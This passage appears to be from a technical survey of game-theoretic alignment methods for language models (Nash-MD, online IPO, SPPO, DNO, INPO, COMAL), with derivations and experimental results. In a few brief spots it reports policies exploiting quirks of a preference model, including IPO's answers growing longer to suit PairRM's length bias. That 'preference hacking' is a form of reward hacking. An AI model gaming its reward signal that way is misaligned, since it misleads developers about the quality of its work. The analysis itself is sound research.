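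The coefficient τ therefore affects both speed and bias. In a small game tested by Wang and colleagues, stronger regularisation made the policy converge faster, but to a point farther from the original equilibrium. For ordinary mirror descent, the error bound shrinks by a fraction of about τ² per step when τ is small and η is as large as the theorem permits, so a tenfold smaller τ requires about a hundred times as many steps. Guaranteeing that an opponent that always gives the same 200-token response wins at most 51% of the time requires τ = 0.00007. At that value, the bound would take more than 100 million steps to halve.

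## How much of the reference policy to mix into the opponent (2023–2024)

The theory of Nash-MD ties the mixture weight β to the step size, and both shrink during training. When Munos and colleagues applied the algorithm to language models, they made β a constant, independent of τ and η, that the developer sets from 0 (self-play) to 1 (playing against the reference policy). Their experiments favoured a small β. But a constant β changes the policy that training converges to, and mixing made no measurable difference when a largely overlapping group at Google DeepMind tuned the methods separately a few months later.

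### Nash-MD as a policy gradient

The language-model version is called Nash-MD-PG, for "policy gradient". At each step the current policy π writes a response y, the opponent ρ writes a response y′ to the same prompt, and the preference model compares them. The network's parameters then move in the direction

∇ log π(y) · [ P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 − τ log(π(y)/μ(y)) ], with ρ(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−β) μ(y)^β.

The gradient ∇ log π(y) is the direction that makes y more probable. If y's win probability against the opponent exceeds 1/2 by more than the penalty for drifting from μ, the bracket is positive and the step raises y's probability. Subtracting 1/2 leaves the average step unchanged and makes individual steps less noisy.

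Tabular Nash-MD solves a small optimisation problem exactly at every step, while Nash-MD-PG takes a single gradient step on it and then rebuilds the opponent. Nash-MD-PG also penalises distance from μ instead of distance from the mixture ρ. The different penalty matters little for a single step, because at the current policy the gradient of KL(π, ρ) is exactly β times the gradient of KL(π, μ).

The mixture is harder to apply to a language model, which writes one token at a time, because normalising π^(1−β) μ^β requires a sum over every possible response. Munos and colleagues therefore mix at each token. They run both models on the text so far, average their log-probabilities for the next token with weights 1−β and β, normalise the result, and sample from it. Generating the opponent's response this way takes two model evaluations per token, while self-play takes one. The reference model has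 to be in memory anyway to compute the penalty.

Mixing token by token gives a different opponent from mixing over whole texts. Suppose β = 1/2 and both models open with word X or word Y with equal probability. After Y, their continuations are identical. After X, one continues with u 90% of the time and v 10% of the time, and the other does the reverse. The token-by-token mixture opens with X half the time. The true mixture multiplies the weight of each opening by the overlap of what follows it, which is 1 after Y and 2√(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6 after X, so it opens with X only 37.5% of the time. It gives less weight to openings after which the models diverge, while the token-by-token mixture weights each opening without regard to what follows. These overlaps multiply along a text, so an overlap of 0.99 per token comes to 0.13 over 200 tokens. Munos and colleagues left the size of the difference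 to future work, so the theorems about Nash-MD's opponent apply only loosely to the one they trained against.

They also tried Nash-EMA-PG, a relative of fictitious play that needs less compute. Its opponent is a single network whose parameters are an exponential moving average of the policy's past parameters. A decay rate of 0.999 averages over roughly the last thousand steps. Sampling from this opponent takes no more compute than self-play, but it only roughly approximates the average of the past policies.

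### The summarisation experiment

The task was summarising Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The preference model had three billion parameters and was trained on 92,820 human comparisons. It matched the human choice in at most about 78% of held-out comparisons, against 76% for a reward model of the same size. The policies were smaller and all started from the same supervised model, which also served as μ. Munos and colleagues trained each policy for 10,000 steps with τ = 0.008, then used PaLM 2 Large, a much larger language model, to compare 2,000 pairs of summaries for every pair of policies.

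Each row below gives one policy's win rates. The reward-model baseline is the standard pipeline, with its own τ of 0.05.

| β in training | vs reference | vs reward-model baseline | vs self-play (β = 0) | vs β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.3% | 48.9% | 50% | 78.9% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% | 59.2% | 83.7% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% | 50.4% | 80.4% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% | 54.5% | 81.3% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% | 83.9% |
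| 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% | 45.1% | 79.0% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% | 31.0% | 65.8% |
| 1 | 94.3% | 14.8% | 21.1% | 50% |

The policy trained with β = 0.125 beat all thirteen others in the comparison. The Nash-EMA policies won 27% to 45% of their comparisons with it. The averaged network beat the final one 66% of the time with a decay rate of 0.9995, but lost narrowly with a rate of 0.999.

Munos and colleagues conclude that values from 0.125 to 0.375 consistently beat both extremes. The evidence that these values beat β = 1 is overwhelming, but the evidence that they beat self-play is weaker. The judge's sampling error is about 2.3 percentage points, so the policy with β = 0.25 only tied with self-play. The results against self-play also go up and down as β rises (59%, 50%, 55%, 50%), which is unlikely if β has a smooth effect. The sampling error doesn't include differences between training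 runs, which probably account for some of the nine-point lead at 0.125.

The β = 1 policy was trained only to beat the reference, yet it beat the reference less often than any of the other policies did. Munos and colleagues suspect "preference hacking", meaning that the policy exploited quirks of the preference model. I doubt this, because the β = 1 policy also did worst against the reference in the regularised game when scored by the preference model used in training, with 93.3% compared with 98.6% for β = 0.125. A policy that had fully exploited that model would have come first on that score. I think it is more likely that the run had not finished. Once a policy wins nearly every comparison with a weak opponent, most of its responses earn about the same payoff, so the gradient provides little signal for improving it further.

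Munos and colleagues meant the experiment as an illustration. They used one set of hyperparameters for all the game-theoretic methods and did not try to optimise it. They also warn that the reward-model baseline is not directly comparable with the other methods, because those learned from a preference model, which may differ in quality from the reward model.

### What a constant β converges to

Suppose training succeeds and Nash-MD-PG comes to rest. For a policy that can adjust every probability freely, the average step is zero only when P(y ≻ ρ) − τ log(π(y)/μ(y)) is the same for every response, so

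π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ ρ)/τ).

The trained policy is the regularised best response to its opponent. Tabular Nash-MD with a constant step converges to the same kind of point, with ητ in place of β, so by the same algebra the opponent here is the regularised equilibrium for the larger coefficient τ/(1 − β). Smaller steps removed the bias in the tabular algorithm, but changing the learning rate or training for longer does not remove it here. The policy is the regularised equilibrium for τ only if β = 0 or in special cases, such as when μ is already the equilibrium. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, prove the same result.

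For the three annotators, with τ = 0.1 and μ = (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), the policies are as follows.

| β | Coefficient of the opponent's game | A | B | C | Guaranteed win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.419 | 0.230 | 0.352 | 46.8% |
| 0.125 | 0.114 | 0.419 | 0.221 | 0.359 | 46.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.133 | 0.421 | 0.212 | 0.366 | 46.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.431 | 0.192 | 0.377 | 46.0% |
| 1 | opponent is μ | 0.479 | 0.158 | 0.363 | 44.6% |

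A β of 0.125 barely lowers performance here. At β = 0.5, most of the improvement over the reference policy's 45.8% is gone, and β = 1, which is IPO, scores below the reference policy.

If mixing makes the destination slightly worse, its benefit has to lie in the route. Take exact mirror descent on the regularised game, but against the mixture:

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ) exp(η P(y ≻ ρₜ)).

Raise this to the power 1 − β and multiply by μ^β. The result is a rule for the opponent alone:

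ρₜ₊₁(y) ∝ ρₜ(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ) exp((1 − β) η P(y ≻ ρₜ)).

This is ordinary mirror descent with self-play on the game with coefficient τ/(1 − β) and step size (1 − β)η. Mixing leaves the pull towards μ unchanged but multiplies the part of the update that causes circling by 1 − β, so it stabilises training in the same way as a larger τ would. The linear convergence bound of Liu and colleagues also applies to the opponent. With τ = 0.1 and the largest step size the bound allows, the error bound falls by about 1.0% per step at β = 0 and 3.7% at β = 0.5.

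In this idealised setting, adjusting β therefore does little that adjusting τ can't. For example, with a penalty of 0.05 and β = 0.5, the opponent changes exactly as the policy would in plain self-play with a penalty of 0.1 and half the step size.

### Online IPO is self-play

The original IPO trains on recorded comparisons, with whatever policy produced them as the opponent. Calandriello and colleagues changed only the data. In their *online IPO*, the current policy π writes both responses, a preference model labels them, and the IPO regression runs on the new pair. The gradient is computed as if the pair did not depend on π, and the resulting method is regularised self-play.

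Write h(y) = log(π(y)/μ(y)). When y wins, IPO pushes h(y) − h(y′) towards 1/(2τ), and when it loses, towards −1/(2τ). Averaged over the two outcomes, the squared error is, up to a constant,

[ h(y) − h(y′) − (P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2)/τ ]².

Its gradient is twice the bracket times ∇ log π(y) − ∇ log π(y′). Swapping y and y′ reverses the sign of both factors, so on average the two halves contribute equally and we can keep only the terms with ∇ log π(y). Now average over y′. P(y ≻ y′) becomes P(y ≻ π), and h(y′) becomes a constant, which drops out because ∇ log π(y) averages to zero under π. What remains is

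−(4/τ) × the average over y of ∇ log π(y) · [ P(y ≻ π) − 1/2 − τ log(π(y)/μ(y)) ].

Gradient descent on this loss moves the policy, on average, in the same direction as Nash-MD-PG with β = 0, so the regression's stationary point is the regularised equilibrium. Tiapkin and colleagues add that the updates also match for each sampled pair, apart from scaling and clipping, if self-play uses each response as the baseline for the other. They later proved convergence for neural-network policies under certain conditions.

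Online DPO does not have this property. Calandriello and colleagues show that with only two possible responses, the regularised equilibrium is a stationary point of online DPO only if people are evenly split between the two. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the usual reward-model solution is a stationary point instead.

*IPO-MD* restores the mixture by drawing both responses from ρ, whereas Nash-MD-PG draws one from π and one from ρ. At the regression's fixed point, h(y) equals P(y ≻ ρ)/τ plus a constant, so IPO-MD and Nash-MD-PG have the same fixed point for a given β. They approach it differently because IPO-MD weights responses by their probability under ρ. Calandriello and colleagues omit a term from their gradient formula for IPO-MD, reasoning that ∇ log π(y) averages to zero under ρ as well. This is true at β = 0 but not in general. With two responses and a softmax policy, for example,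 the average is the difference between the probabilities that ρ and π give the first response. The error doesn't change the fixed point, which follows from the regression itself.

### The mixture after tuning

Calandriello and colleagues returned to summarisation with policies of 770 million parameters. This time they trained on prompts from XSum, a set of news articles, for up to 30,000 steps, and tuned each method separately. They picked the checkpoint that did best against a reward-model baseline, reran each method with three random seeds, and again used PaLM 2 as the judge.

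Online IPO won 79.1% of comparisons against the reward-model baseline, 62.1% against Nash-MD-PG and 60.8% against online DPO. Against IPO-MD it won 51.5%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. IPO-MD differed from online IPO only in the mixture, using β = 0.125, the better of the two values tried. After tuning, β = 0.125 therefore gave no detectable advantage over plain self-play. Calandriello and colleagues report that mixing helped most of the time in a separate sweep over β, which used a lower learning rate than the best run and a different number of steps. Both findings would be consistent with the mixture helping mainly when the other settings are poorly tuned, but neither experiment isolates that explanation.

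At β = 0.125, the mixture changes the fixed point too little to explain the gap between online IPO and Nash-MD-PG. Calandriello and colleagues give a condition under which using both responses in each update reduces noise. The two methods also ended up with very different settings, with τ = 1 for online IPO and 0.008 for Nash-MD-PG, and a learning rate about three times as high for IPO.

The value τ = 1 is hard to reconcile with the theory. At the fixed point, training changes the odds between two responses by at most a factor of exp(1/τ), because win rates differ by at most one. With τ = 1 this factor is e ≈ 2.7, and a short calculation shows that no such policy can beat the reference more than 74.5% of the time. In the earlier experiment, a reward-model baseline beat its reference 99% of the time. The new baseline came from the same selection protocol, and online IPO beat it comfortably,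 so the trained policy was almost certainly far from the equilibrium for τ = 1. One possible reason is that the online loss compares only responses the current policy still produces. If these have all become more probable than under μ by a similar factor, their differences in h are small and the penalty hardly pulls the policy back. In practice, τ may therefore be a poor predictor of the policy a run ends with, and the same caution applies to interpreting τ/(1 − β) as the effective coefficient in a real training run.

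### Defaults and later practice

Nash-MD is available in TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models on feedback. According to the library's documentation page, *Nash-MD Trainer*, `beta` is the penalty weight, which is τ here, and `mixture_coef` sets the mixture. The default `mixture_coef` is 0.5, which gives the two models equal weight. That is four times the value that did best in both sets of experiments, and in the idealised analysis it doubles the opponent's τ. Users can also supply a list with one value per epoch, which lets them roughly imitate the vanishing weight in the theory.

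The main example on Hugging Face's Nash-MD page once used a pairwise judge but now uses a reward model that scores each response separately. Preferences derived from such scores cannot form cycles, so a user who follows the example runs Nash-MD's training procedure without the cyclic preferences that motivated it. The trainer has also moved from the main package to an experimental one.

Some later methods don't use the mixture. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) argue in *RSPO* that the mixture needs a special sampling procedure and works only with the KL penalty. Their method has the policy play against itself and adds the penalty directly to the loss, which allows other measures of distance from μ. With a tuned penalty, a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model had a length-adjusted win rate of 35.4% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, compared with 28.5% for the same self-play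 method without a penalty.

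## Self-play methods and the gap between average and final policies (2024)

Online IPO is self-play in the regularised game, which penalises both players for moving away from the reference policy μ. Three other self-play methods from the first half of 2024, SPO, SPPO and DNO, drop that penalty and target the equilibrium of the original preference game. Dropping it avoids the bias that τ introduces but brings back the circling of plain mirror descent. Their convergence guarantees therefore cover the average of all the policies produced during training, while developers use a single policy, usually the last.

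### SPO: one player and an average

Earlier algorithms for preference games trained two policies against each other, which is often unstable and takes twice the memory. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) showed that one policy is enough because the game is symmetric. Their method, *self-play preference optimization* (SPO), trains that policy against itself.

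The guarantee rests on *regret*, which is how much more the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, would have won against the same opponents. Call the regret after T steps R(T). In self-play the policy wins exactly half its comparisons with itself, so for every policy π,

Σₜ P(π ≻ πₜ) − T/2 ≤ R(T), and therefore P(π ≻ π̄) ≤ 1/2 + R(T)/T,

where π̄ is the average of the T policies. The duality gap of π̄ is at most 2R(T)/T. With multiplicative weights, this gives the 1/√T rate already derived for the average policy, but any other learning rule whose regret grows more slowly than T also works. Swamy and colleagues prove a faster rate, about 1/T, for problems where one policy beats every other by more than the others beat each other. None of this limits how far the final policy can be from equilibrium.

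In practice, SPO keeps a queue of 10 to 100 recent attempts at a task, rewards each new attempt by the share of the queue that it beats, and passes the reward to a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Swamy and colleagues tested it on small games and simulated robots, not on language models. When three groups of annotators together produced cyclic preferences over three options, SPO found the equilibrium almost exactly. A reward-model method typically settled on a single option, even though it kept updating its model with new comparisons.

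Another of their experiments shows the circling directly. A simulated four-legged robot walks on a plane, and each finishing direction loses to the directions just ahead of it around the circle. During training, the robot's finishing point moved in full circles. Averaged over the whole run, the policy covered all directions evenly, which is the equilibrium, but a policy saved at any one moment would favour some directions and lose to those just ahead of them.

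### Why the final policy drifts outward

In the running example, plain self-play moves away from the equilibrium at every step. The same happens in any preference game with an equilibrium π\* that gives every response some probability. No response can beat π\* more than half the time, and the average win rate of π\* against itself is 1/2, so every response must win exactly half the time against π\*. It follows that P(π\* ≻ π) = 1/2 for every policy π. Taking logarithms of the multiplicative-weights update and averaging them under π\* gives

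KL(π\*, πₜ₊₁) − KL(π\*, πₜ) = log Zₜ − η/2.

This is the same drift term as in the running example. It is positive for any step size unless every response does equally well against πₜ, in which case πₜ is an equilibrium.

In the running example, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the reference policy (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) is 0.057. One step with η = 10 increases it by log 1.044 ≈ 0.043, to 0.100.

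If π\* gives some responses zero probability, the change in KL has a second term, −η [P(π\* ≻ πₜ) − 1/2]. This term pulls the policy toward π\* while πₜ still produces responses that lose to π\*. When one response beats all the others, the pull outweighs the drift for small enough steps, and the final policy converges to that response. When several responses share the equilibrium, the pull fades as the policy stops producing the rest, and the drift among the remaining responses dominates. Self-play without a penalty is therefore safe when preferences have a clear winner, but the game-theoretic methods are meant for cases where there may not be one.

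### SPPO: a target for each response

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, applied the multiplicative-weights step to language models. The exact step changes log π(y) by η P(y ≻ πₜ) − log Zₜ. Their method, SPPO, fits this change by regression and replaces the unknown log Zₜ with η/2. For responses y sampled from πₜ, it minimises the average of

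[ log(π(y)/πₜ(y)) − η (P̂(y ≻ πₜ) − 1/2) ]²,

where P̂ is the win rate of y among a handful of sampled responses. DPO and IPO control only the gap between the chosen and the rejected response, so both probabilities can fall while the gap widens. SPPO gives each response its own target, positive for winners and negative for losers. *S-SPPO* (2026) criticises the size of these targets as uncalibrated and rescales them according to how similar the winning and losing responses are in meaning.

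Replacing log Zₜ with η/2 ignores the difference log Zₜ − η/2, which is the outward drift calculated above. The replacement is correct only when every response has the same win rate, in which case there is nothing to learn. Otherwise, the target probabilities add up to more than one. Wu and colleagues justify the constant by assuming that each comparison has a deterministic outcome that is equally likely to favor either response, which makes all the win rates equal in a large sample. The error is less serious than it looks, because subtracting the same constant from every response's target doesn't change the average direction of the first gradient step.

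The theorem assumes that the network solves the regression exactly, with the true log Zₜ. If η is proportional to 1/√T, the duality gap of the average policy then shrinks as 1/√T. The experiments used η = 1,000 and only three iterations. They sampled five responses and counted each as tying with itself, so P̂ can reach 0.9 and the target for log(π/πₜ) can reach 400. But for a 200-token response with an average probability of one half per token under πₜ, this logarithm can't exceed 139, because the new probability can't exceed one. The network can't meet such targets, so in practice the optimiser's learning rate and the length of training largely determine how far the policy moves.

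Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, using a third of them in each iteration. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compared five responses to each prompt, and SPPO trained on the best and the worst. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the judge, on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2. The DPO and IPO columns are for those methods repeated on fresh samples in each iteration.

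| Iteration | SPPO | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 17.1% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| 1 | 24.8% | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 24.2% | 21.1% |
| 3 | 28.5% | 22.3% | 20.1% |

Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SPPO raised the win rate from 22.9% to 38.8%.

When PairRM, the preference model used in training, was the judge, later iterations of all three methods beat earlier ones, and the final IPO model beat the final SPPO model, even though IPO did worst on the outside benchmark. IPO's answers grew from about 1,700 to 2,760 characters between the first and third iterations, and Wu and colleagues suspect that it exploited PairRM's bias toward long answers. Over so few iterations, errors in the preference model probably mattered more than whether the policies would eventually converge.

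### DNO: steady improvement that can go in circles

*Direct Nash optimization*, or DNO, which Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, proposed at Microsoft Research, aims at the same multiplicative-weights step but fits it as a classification problem. For two responses y and y′, let

Δ = (1/η) [ log(π(y)/πₜ(y)) − log(π(y′)/πₜ(y′)) ].

The loss is the cross-entropy between σ(Δ) and the target σ(P(y ≻ πₜ) − P(y′ ≻ πₜ)). Zₜ cancels in the difference, so DNO doesn't need to approximate it. The result for SPO applies to the average of the policies produced by exact updates. Rosset and colleagues bound the extra error from fitting each update to a finite sample. They also say that deploying the average policy would be unrealistic.

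For the single policies they offer a different guarantee. The exact update maximises P(π ≻ πₜ) − KL(π, πₜ)/η, and keeping πₜ unchanged would score 1/2, so

P(πₜ₊₁ ≻ πₜ) ≥ 1/2 + KL(πₜ₊₁, πₜ)/η.

Each new policy beats the one before it. Rosset and colleagues call this monotonic improvement and argue that it eases the worry that only the average policy converges. The guarantee is weak when preferences form cycles, because each policy can beat its predecessor and the last can still be worse than the first. In the running example with η = 10, the sixth policy gives B a probability of 88%. Each policy up to that point beats its predecessor, but the sixth loses to the original reference policy 53% of the time. Its duality gap is 0.271, compared with 0.083 for the reference and 0.060 for the average of all seven policies, including the reference. The first four policies after the reference all beat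 it, so an experiment with three iterations would have missed the problem.

The version Rosset and colleagues trained differs from the theory in several ways. It uses the DPO loss, with the current policy πₜ as the reference in each iteration. GPT-4 Turbo scores five responses from the policy and one of its own, and only pairs with a large difference in score enter the training data. The data also includes a declining share of pairs from earlier iterations. They describe this version as a carefully designed form of iterative DPO.

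Three iterations on UltraFeedback raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of Orca-2.5, a model with seven billion parameters, from 10.8% to 22.6%. A run with ten times as many prompts and six iterations reached 33.1%. The abstract reports a gain of 26 points, from 7% to 33%, but the 7% is not adjusted for length. Using length-adjusted figures for both, the gain is 22 points. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions that GPT-4 scores out of ten, the longer run raised the model's score only slightly, from 6.88 to 6.97.

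The choice of training pairs had a large effect. After three iterations on UltraFeedback, the unadjusted win rate was 25.0%. It was 19.2% when training used only pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo's answer had scored higher, and 16.1% when training treated that answer as the winner regardless of its score. By the third iteration, the policy's own response beat GPT-4 Turbo's in 64% of the new pairs, so always favouring GPT-4 Turbo would have discarded many useful pairs or reversed their labels.

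### Repeating DNO on other models

In 2024, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues ran experiments with an independent reimplementation of DNO, which they published in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026). GPT-4o supplied the model answers, rated the responses and judged the AlpacaEval comparisons. Over three iterations, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B Instruct. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, without this training, scored 41.4%.

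GPT-4o's role as teacher, opponent and judge may have inflated these gains, since language models tend to favour text that resembles their own. When Llama 3.1 70B rated the responses instead, the smaller Llama model kept 62% of its gain, and when Mistral Large did, the Mistral model kept 82%. This suggests that much of the improvement doesn't depend on GPT-4o's ratings, although GPT-4o was still the judge. Response length is another concern, as the Mistral model's answers grew from 1,375 characters to 7,506.

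Tsai and colleagues also removed parts of the procedure one at a time, using the Llama model. The full version scored 43.9% in this series. Removing GPT-4o's answers lowered the score to 37.0%, and accepting only pairs that GPT-4o's answer had won lowered it to 38.0%. Dropping the pairs from earlier iterations lowered the score by about ten points compared with a matched run. Varying the number of responses sampled per prompt from one to seven changed the score by at most 2.1 points, and varying the required difference in ratings also had little effect.

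These comparisons are weaker evidence than they appear from the point differences, because each configuration was trained only once. A separate series used the same required rating difference as the full version but different scripts and a cap on training steps, and it scored only 37.7%. Differences between implementations can therefore be as large as the effects being tested. Most of the drops also appear only in the length-adjusted win rates. Without GPT-4o's answers, for example, the unadjusted win rate fell by less than one point.

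The drop in performance from removing old pairs may be related to circling. Tsai and colleagues suggest that a model trained without these pairs may return to behaviour that earlier training had penalised, which would be consistent with circling, but they measured only overall scores, not the behaviour. They also did not test the average policy, the only one the convergence theorem covers. They point out that the DPO loss treats the winner as certain to win, whereas the target in the theory, σ(P(y ≻ πₜ) − P(y′ ≻ πₜ)), cannot exceed σ(1) ≈ 0.73. Keeping only pairs with very different ratings is meant to reduce this mismatch, but nobody has measured whether it does.

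### INPO: putting the penalty back

Unrolling the updates shows how a penalty towards the reference policy stops the drift. After t steps of plain multiplicative weights from μ, log(πₜ₊₁(y)/μ(y)) equals, up to a constant, η times the sum of y's win rates against all the policies so far. An opponent from a hundred steps ago counts as much as the current one, so the policy keeps responding to opponents that no longer exist. With a penalty of weight τ, the sum becomes

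η Σₛ (1 − ητ)^(t−s) P(y ≻ πₛ), for s from 1 to t,

in which old opponents fade. The larger the penalty, the faster the policy forgets them.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, turned this update into a training loss. The update itself is ordinary mirror descent on the regularised game. *Iterative Nash policy optimization*, or INPO, fits it by an IPO-style regression on pairs. Let

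h(y, y′) = log(π(y)/π(y′)) − ητ log(μ(y)/μ(y′)) − (1 − ητ) log(πₜ(y)/πₜ(y′)).

INPO draws two responses from πₜ, uses a preference model to pick the better one, and minimises the average of (h(y⁺, y⁻) − η/2)². In the first iteration πₜ is μ, and the loss is the IPO loss with coefficient 1/η. INPO needs only the winner of each pair, whereas SPPO has to estimate each response's win rate. The winner is enough because the two responses are independent draws from πₜ, so each serves as a random opponent for the other and the labels average out to the win rates.

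The theorem for exact updates assumes that |log(πₜ(y)/μ(y))| never exceeds some bound B. With C = max(Bτ, 1), each step then satisfies

KL(π\*, πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π\*, πₜ) + 8C²η²,

where π\* is now the regularised equilibrium. The shrinking step size from the Nash-MD theorem, η = 2/(τ(t+2)), gives

KL(π\*, π_T) ≤ 32C²/(τ²(T+1)).

The final policy therefore converges at a rate of 1/T, without any averaging.

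The boundedness assumption, which Zhou and colleagues criticize as unverified, holds automatically for exact updates starting from μ. Suppose that log(πₜ/μ) differs by at most 1/τ between any two responses. Win rates differ by at most one, so the next step multiplies this difference by 1 − ητ and adds at most η, which again gives at most 1/τ. Both policies' probabilities add up to one, so log(πₜ/μ) cannot be positive for every response or negative for every response, and its absolute value is therefore also at most 1/τ. For any τ up to 1 we can then set C = 1, which makes the bound four times the one for Nash-MD. The linear rate that Liu and colleagues proved also applies to this update for small enough constant steps. The assumption remains unverified for a neural network trained on a finite sample, since nothing keeps its probability ratios within these limits.

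Zhang and colleagues trained a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B for three iterations. The table shows its length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 when a reward model labelled the data and when a pairwise preference model did.

| Method | Reward model | Preference model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 28.3% | 28.5% |
| SPPO | not tested | 32.8% |
| INPO | 37.6% | 42.6% |

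INPO beats iterative DPO by nine points even in the first column, where the preferences come from scores and cannot form cycles. Most of its advantage must therefore come from something other than handling cyclic preferences. Tuning may account for part of it, since Zhang and colleagues searched over five step sizes for INPO and report no similar search for the other methods. When they started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model already trained on preferences, INPO's lead over SPPO shrank from ten points to under three.

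The training pairs also departed from the derivation, because the two responses in each pair were not independent draws from πₜ. The policy generated eight responses to each prompt, and a knockout tournament selected an overall winner and loser. This took eleven comparisons, far fewer than comparing every response with every other.

In the notation used here, the experiments had a step size of η = 200 and τ = 1/600, so ητ = 1/3. By the third update, win rates from the first iteration had a weight of 4/9 and those from the second a weight of 2/3. Because training starts at μ, the first update is the same with or without the penalty, which could affect only the second and third. Removing the penalty lowered the AlpacaEval score from 42.6% to 41.6%, and the score on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical prompts, from 37.8% to 36.5%. Zhang and colleagues call this a clear margin. With one run per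 setting, it is weak evidence that the penalty helps, although scores were higher with it on all three benchmarks and with both sources of labels. Three iterations are also too few to test convergence, since the theorem's bound on the KL divergence after three steps at τ = 1/600 is about 2.9 million.

Shani and colleagues (2024) extended regularised self-play to conversations in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*. Annotators compare whole conversations, and the algorithm, MTPO, works out how much each turn contributed to the result. Its final policy also converges to the regularised equilibrium, but the guaranteed rate of convergence depends on the smallest probability the reference policy gives any response, which is tiny for long texts. In a simulated teaching task, a neural-network version did better than standard training with a reward model.

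RSPO, from Tang and colleagues, can add different penalties to the SPPO loss. In their experiments, KL(μ, π), which penalises the policy for abandoning responses that the reference would give, shortened the policy's answers, while KL(π, μ), the penalty in the regularised game, raised the unadjusted win rate. A weighted combination of the two produced RSPO's seven-point gain over unpenalised self-play on AlpacaEval 2. INPO gained only one point from its penalty, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on the form of the penalty and the method it is added to.

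## Moving the reference policy to reach the unregularised equilibrium (2024–2026)

Unregularised methods circle the true equilibrium without reaching it, and adding a penalty makes them converge to one shifted towards the reference policy. In late 2024 two groups working independently, Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, proposed keeping the penalty but moving the reference policy. Their methods solve the regularised game, make its equilibrium the new reference, and repeat. The penalty therefore pulls the policy towards the previous equilibrium instead of the starting model. Its only purpose is to make each game solvable, whereas Munos and colleagues had treated closeness to the reference partly as a goal.

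Optimisation theorists call this a *proximal-point method*, an idea that dates from the 1970s. Liu and colleagues took their version from a "conceptual prox-method" that Nemirovski published in 2004. They add that the same approach had already helped train strong game-playing programs, including one for the board game Stratego in 2022.

### Why each round brings the policy closer

Let πₖ be the reference after k rounds, with π₀ = μ. The next reference is the equilibrium of the game with penalty τ around πₖ, so it satisfies

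πₖ₊₁(y) ∝ πₖ(y) exp(P(y ≻ πₖ₊₁)/τ).

The update with a moving reference policy looks almost the same as a plain mirror-descent step with η = 1/τ, but its opponent is the new policy instead of the old policy πₖ. Each round therefore needs an inner algorithm to find the new policy.

Let π\* now be an equilibrium of the original game. Take logarithms of the update, average them once under π\* and once under πₖ₊₁, and subtract. The rescaling constant cancels, leaving

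KL(π\*, πₖ₊₁) = KL(π\*, πₖ) − KL(πₖ₊₁, πₖ) − (1/τ)[P(π\* ≻ πₖ₊₁) − 1/2].

The bracket cannot be negative, because π\* wins at least half the time against every policy. So the divergence from π\* never grows for any value of τ, even if developers change τ between rounds. Ordinary self-play drifts away from π\*, whereas each round here moves the policy towards it by a step of size KL(πₖ₊₁, πₖ). If the policy stops moving while it still gives every response some probability, all responses must have the same win rate against it, so it is an equilibrium of the original game, without the bias caused by τ.

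For the three annotators with τ = 0.1, exact rounds give the following policies.

| Rounds | A | B | C | KL(π\*, πₖ) | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.057 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.419 | 0.230 | 0.352 | 0.030 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 0.335 | 0.261 | 0.404 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.294 | 0.311 | 0.395 | 0.008 | 0.034 |

The first round ends at the regularised equilibrium, where Nash-MD and INPO would stay. The KL divergence roughly halves each round, but the duality gap rises in the third because the policy spirals towards the unregularised equilibrium. The guarantee covers only the divergence, so a single round can leave the policy easier to beat.

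Liu and colleagues' COMAL algorithm is this loop with ordinary mirror descent as the inner solver. They prove that its final policy converges to an equilibrium of the original game if some equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the starting policy can produce. This assumption, which they call mild, is strong for text because it requires every such response to win exactly half the time against that equilibrium. A language model can produce gibberish, which surely wins less often.

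The proof needs the assumption only to keep probabilities away from zero, and the identity above holds without it. Suppose one response beats each of the others with probability at least 1/2 + m. Then π\* always gives that response, and the bracket is at least m times the probability that πₖ₊₁ gives something else. Those probabilities, added over all rounds, cannot exceed τ KL(π\*, μ)/m, so they must shrink to zero. The theorem therefore leaves out an easy case in which the method works anyway. Adding up the logarithms of the update over T rounds also gives a rate that needs no such assumption, though only for the average policy π̄:

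P(y ≻ π̄) ≤ 1/2 + τ log(1/μ(y))/T.

The corresponding bound for plain self-play shrinks only as 1/√T.

### Easy games or few rounds

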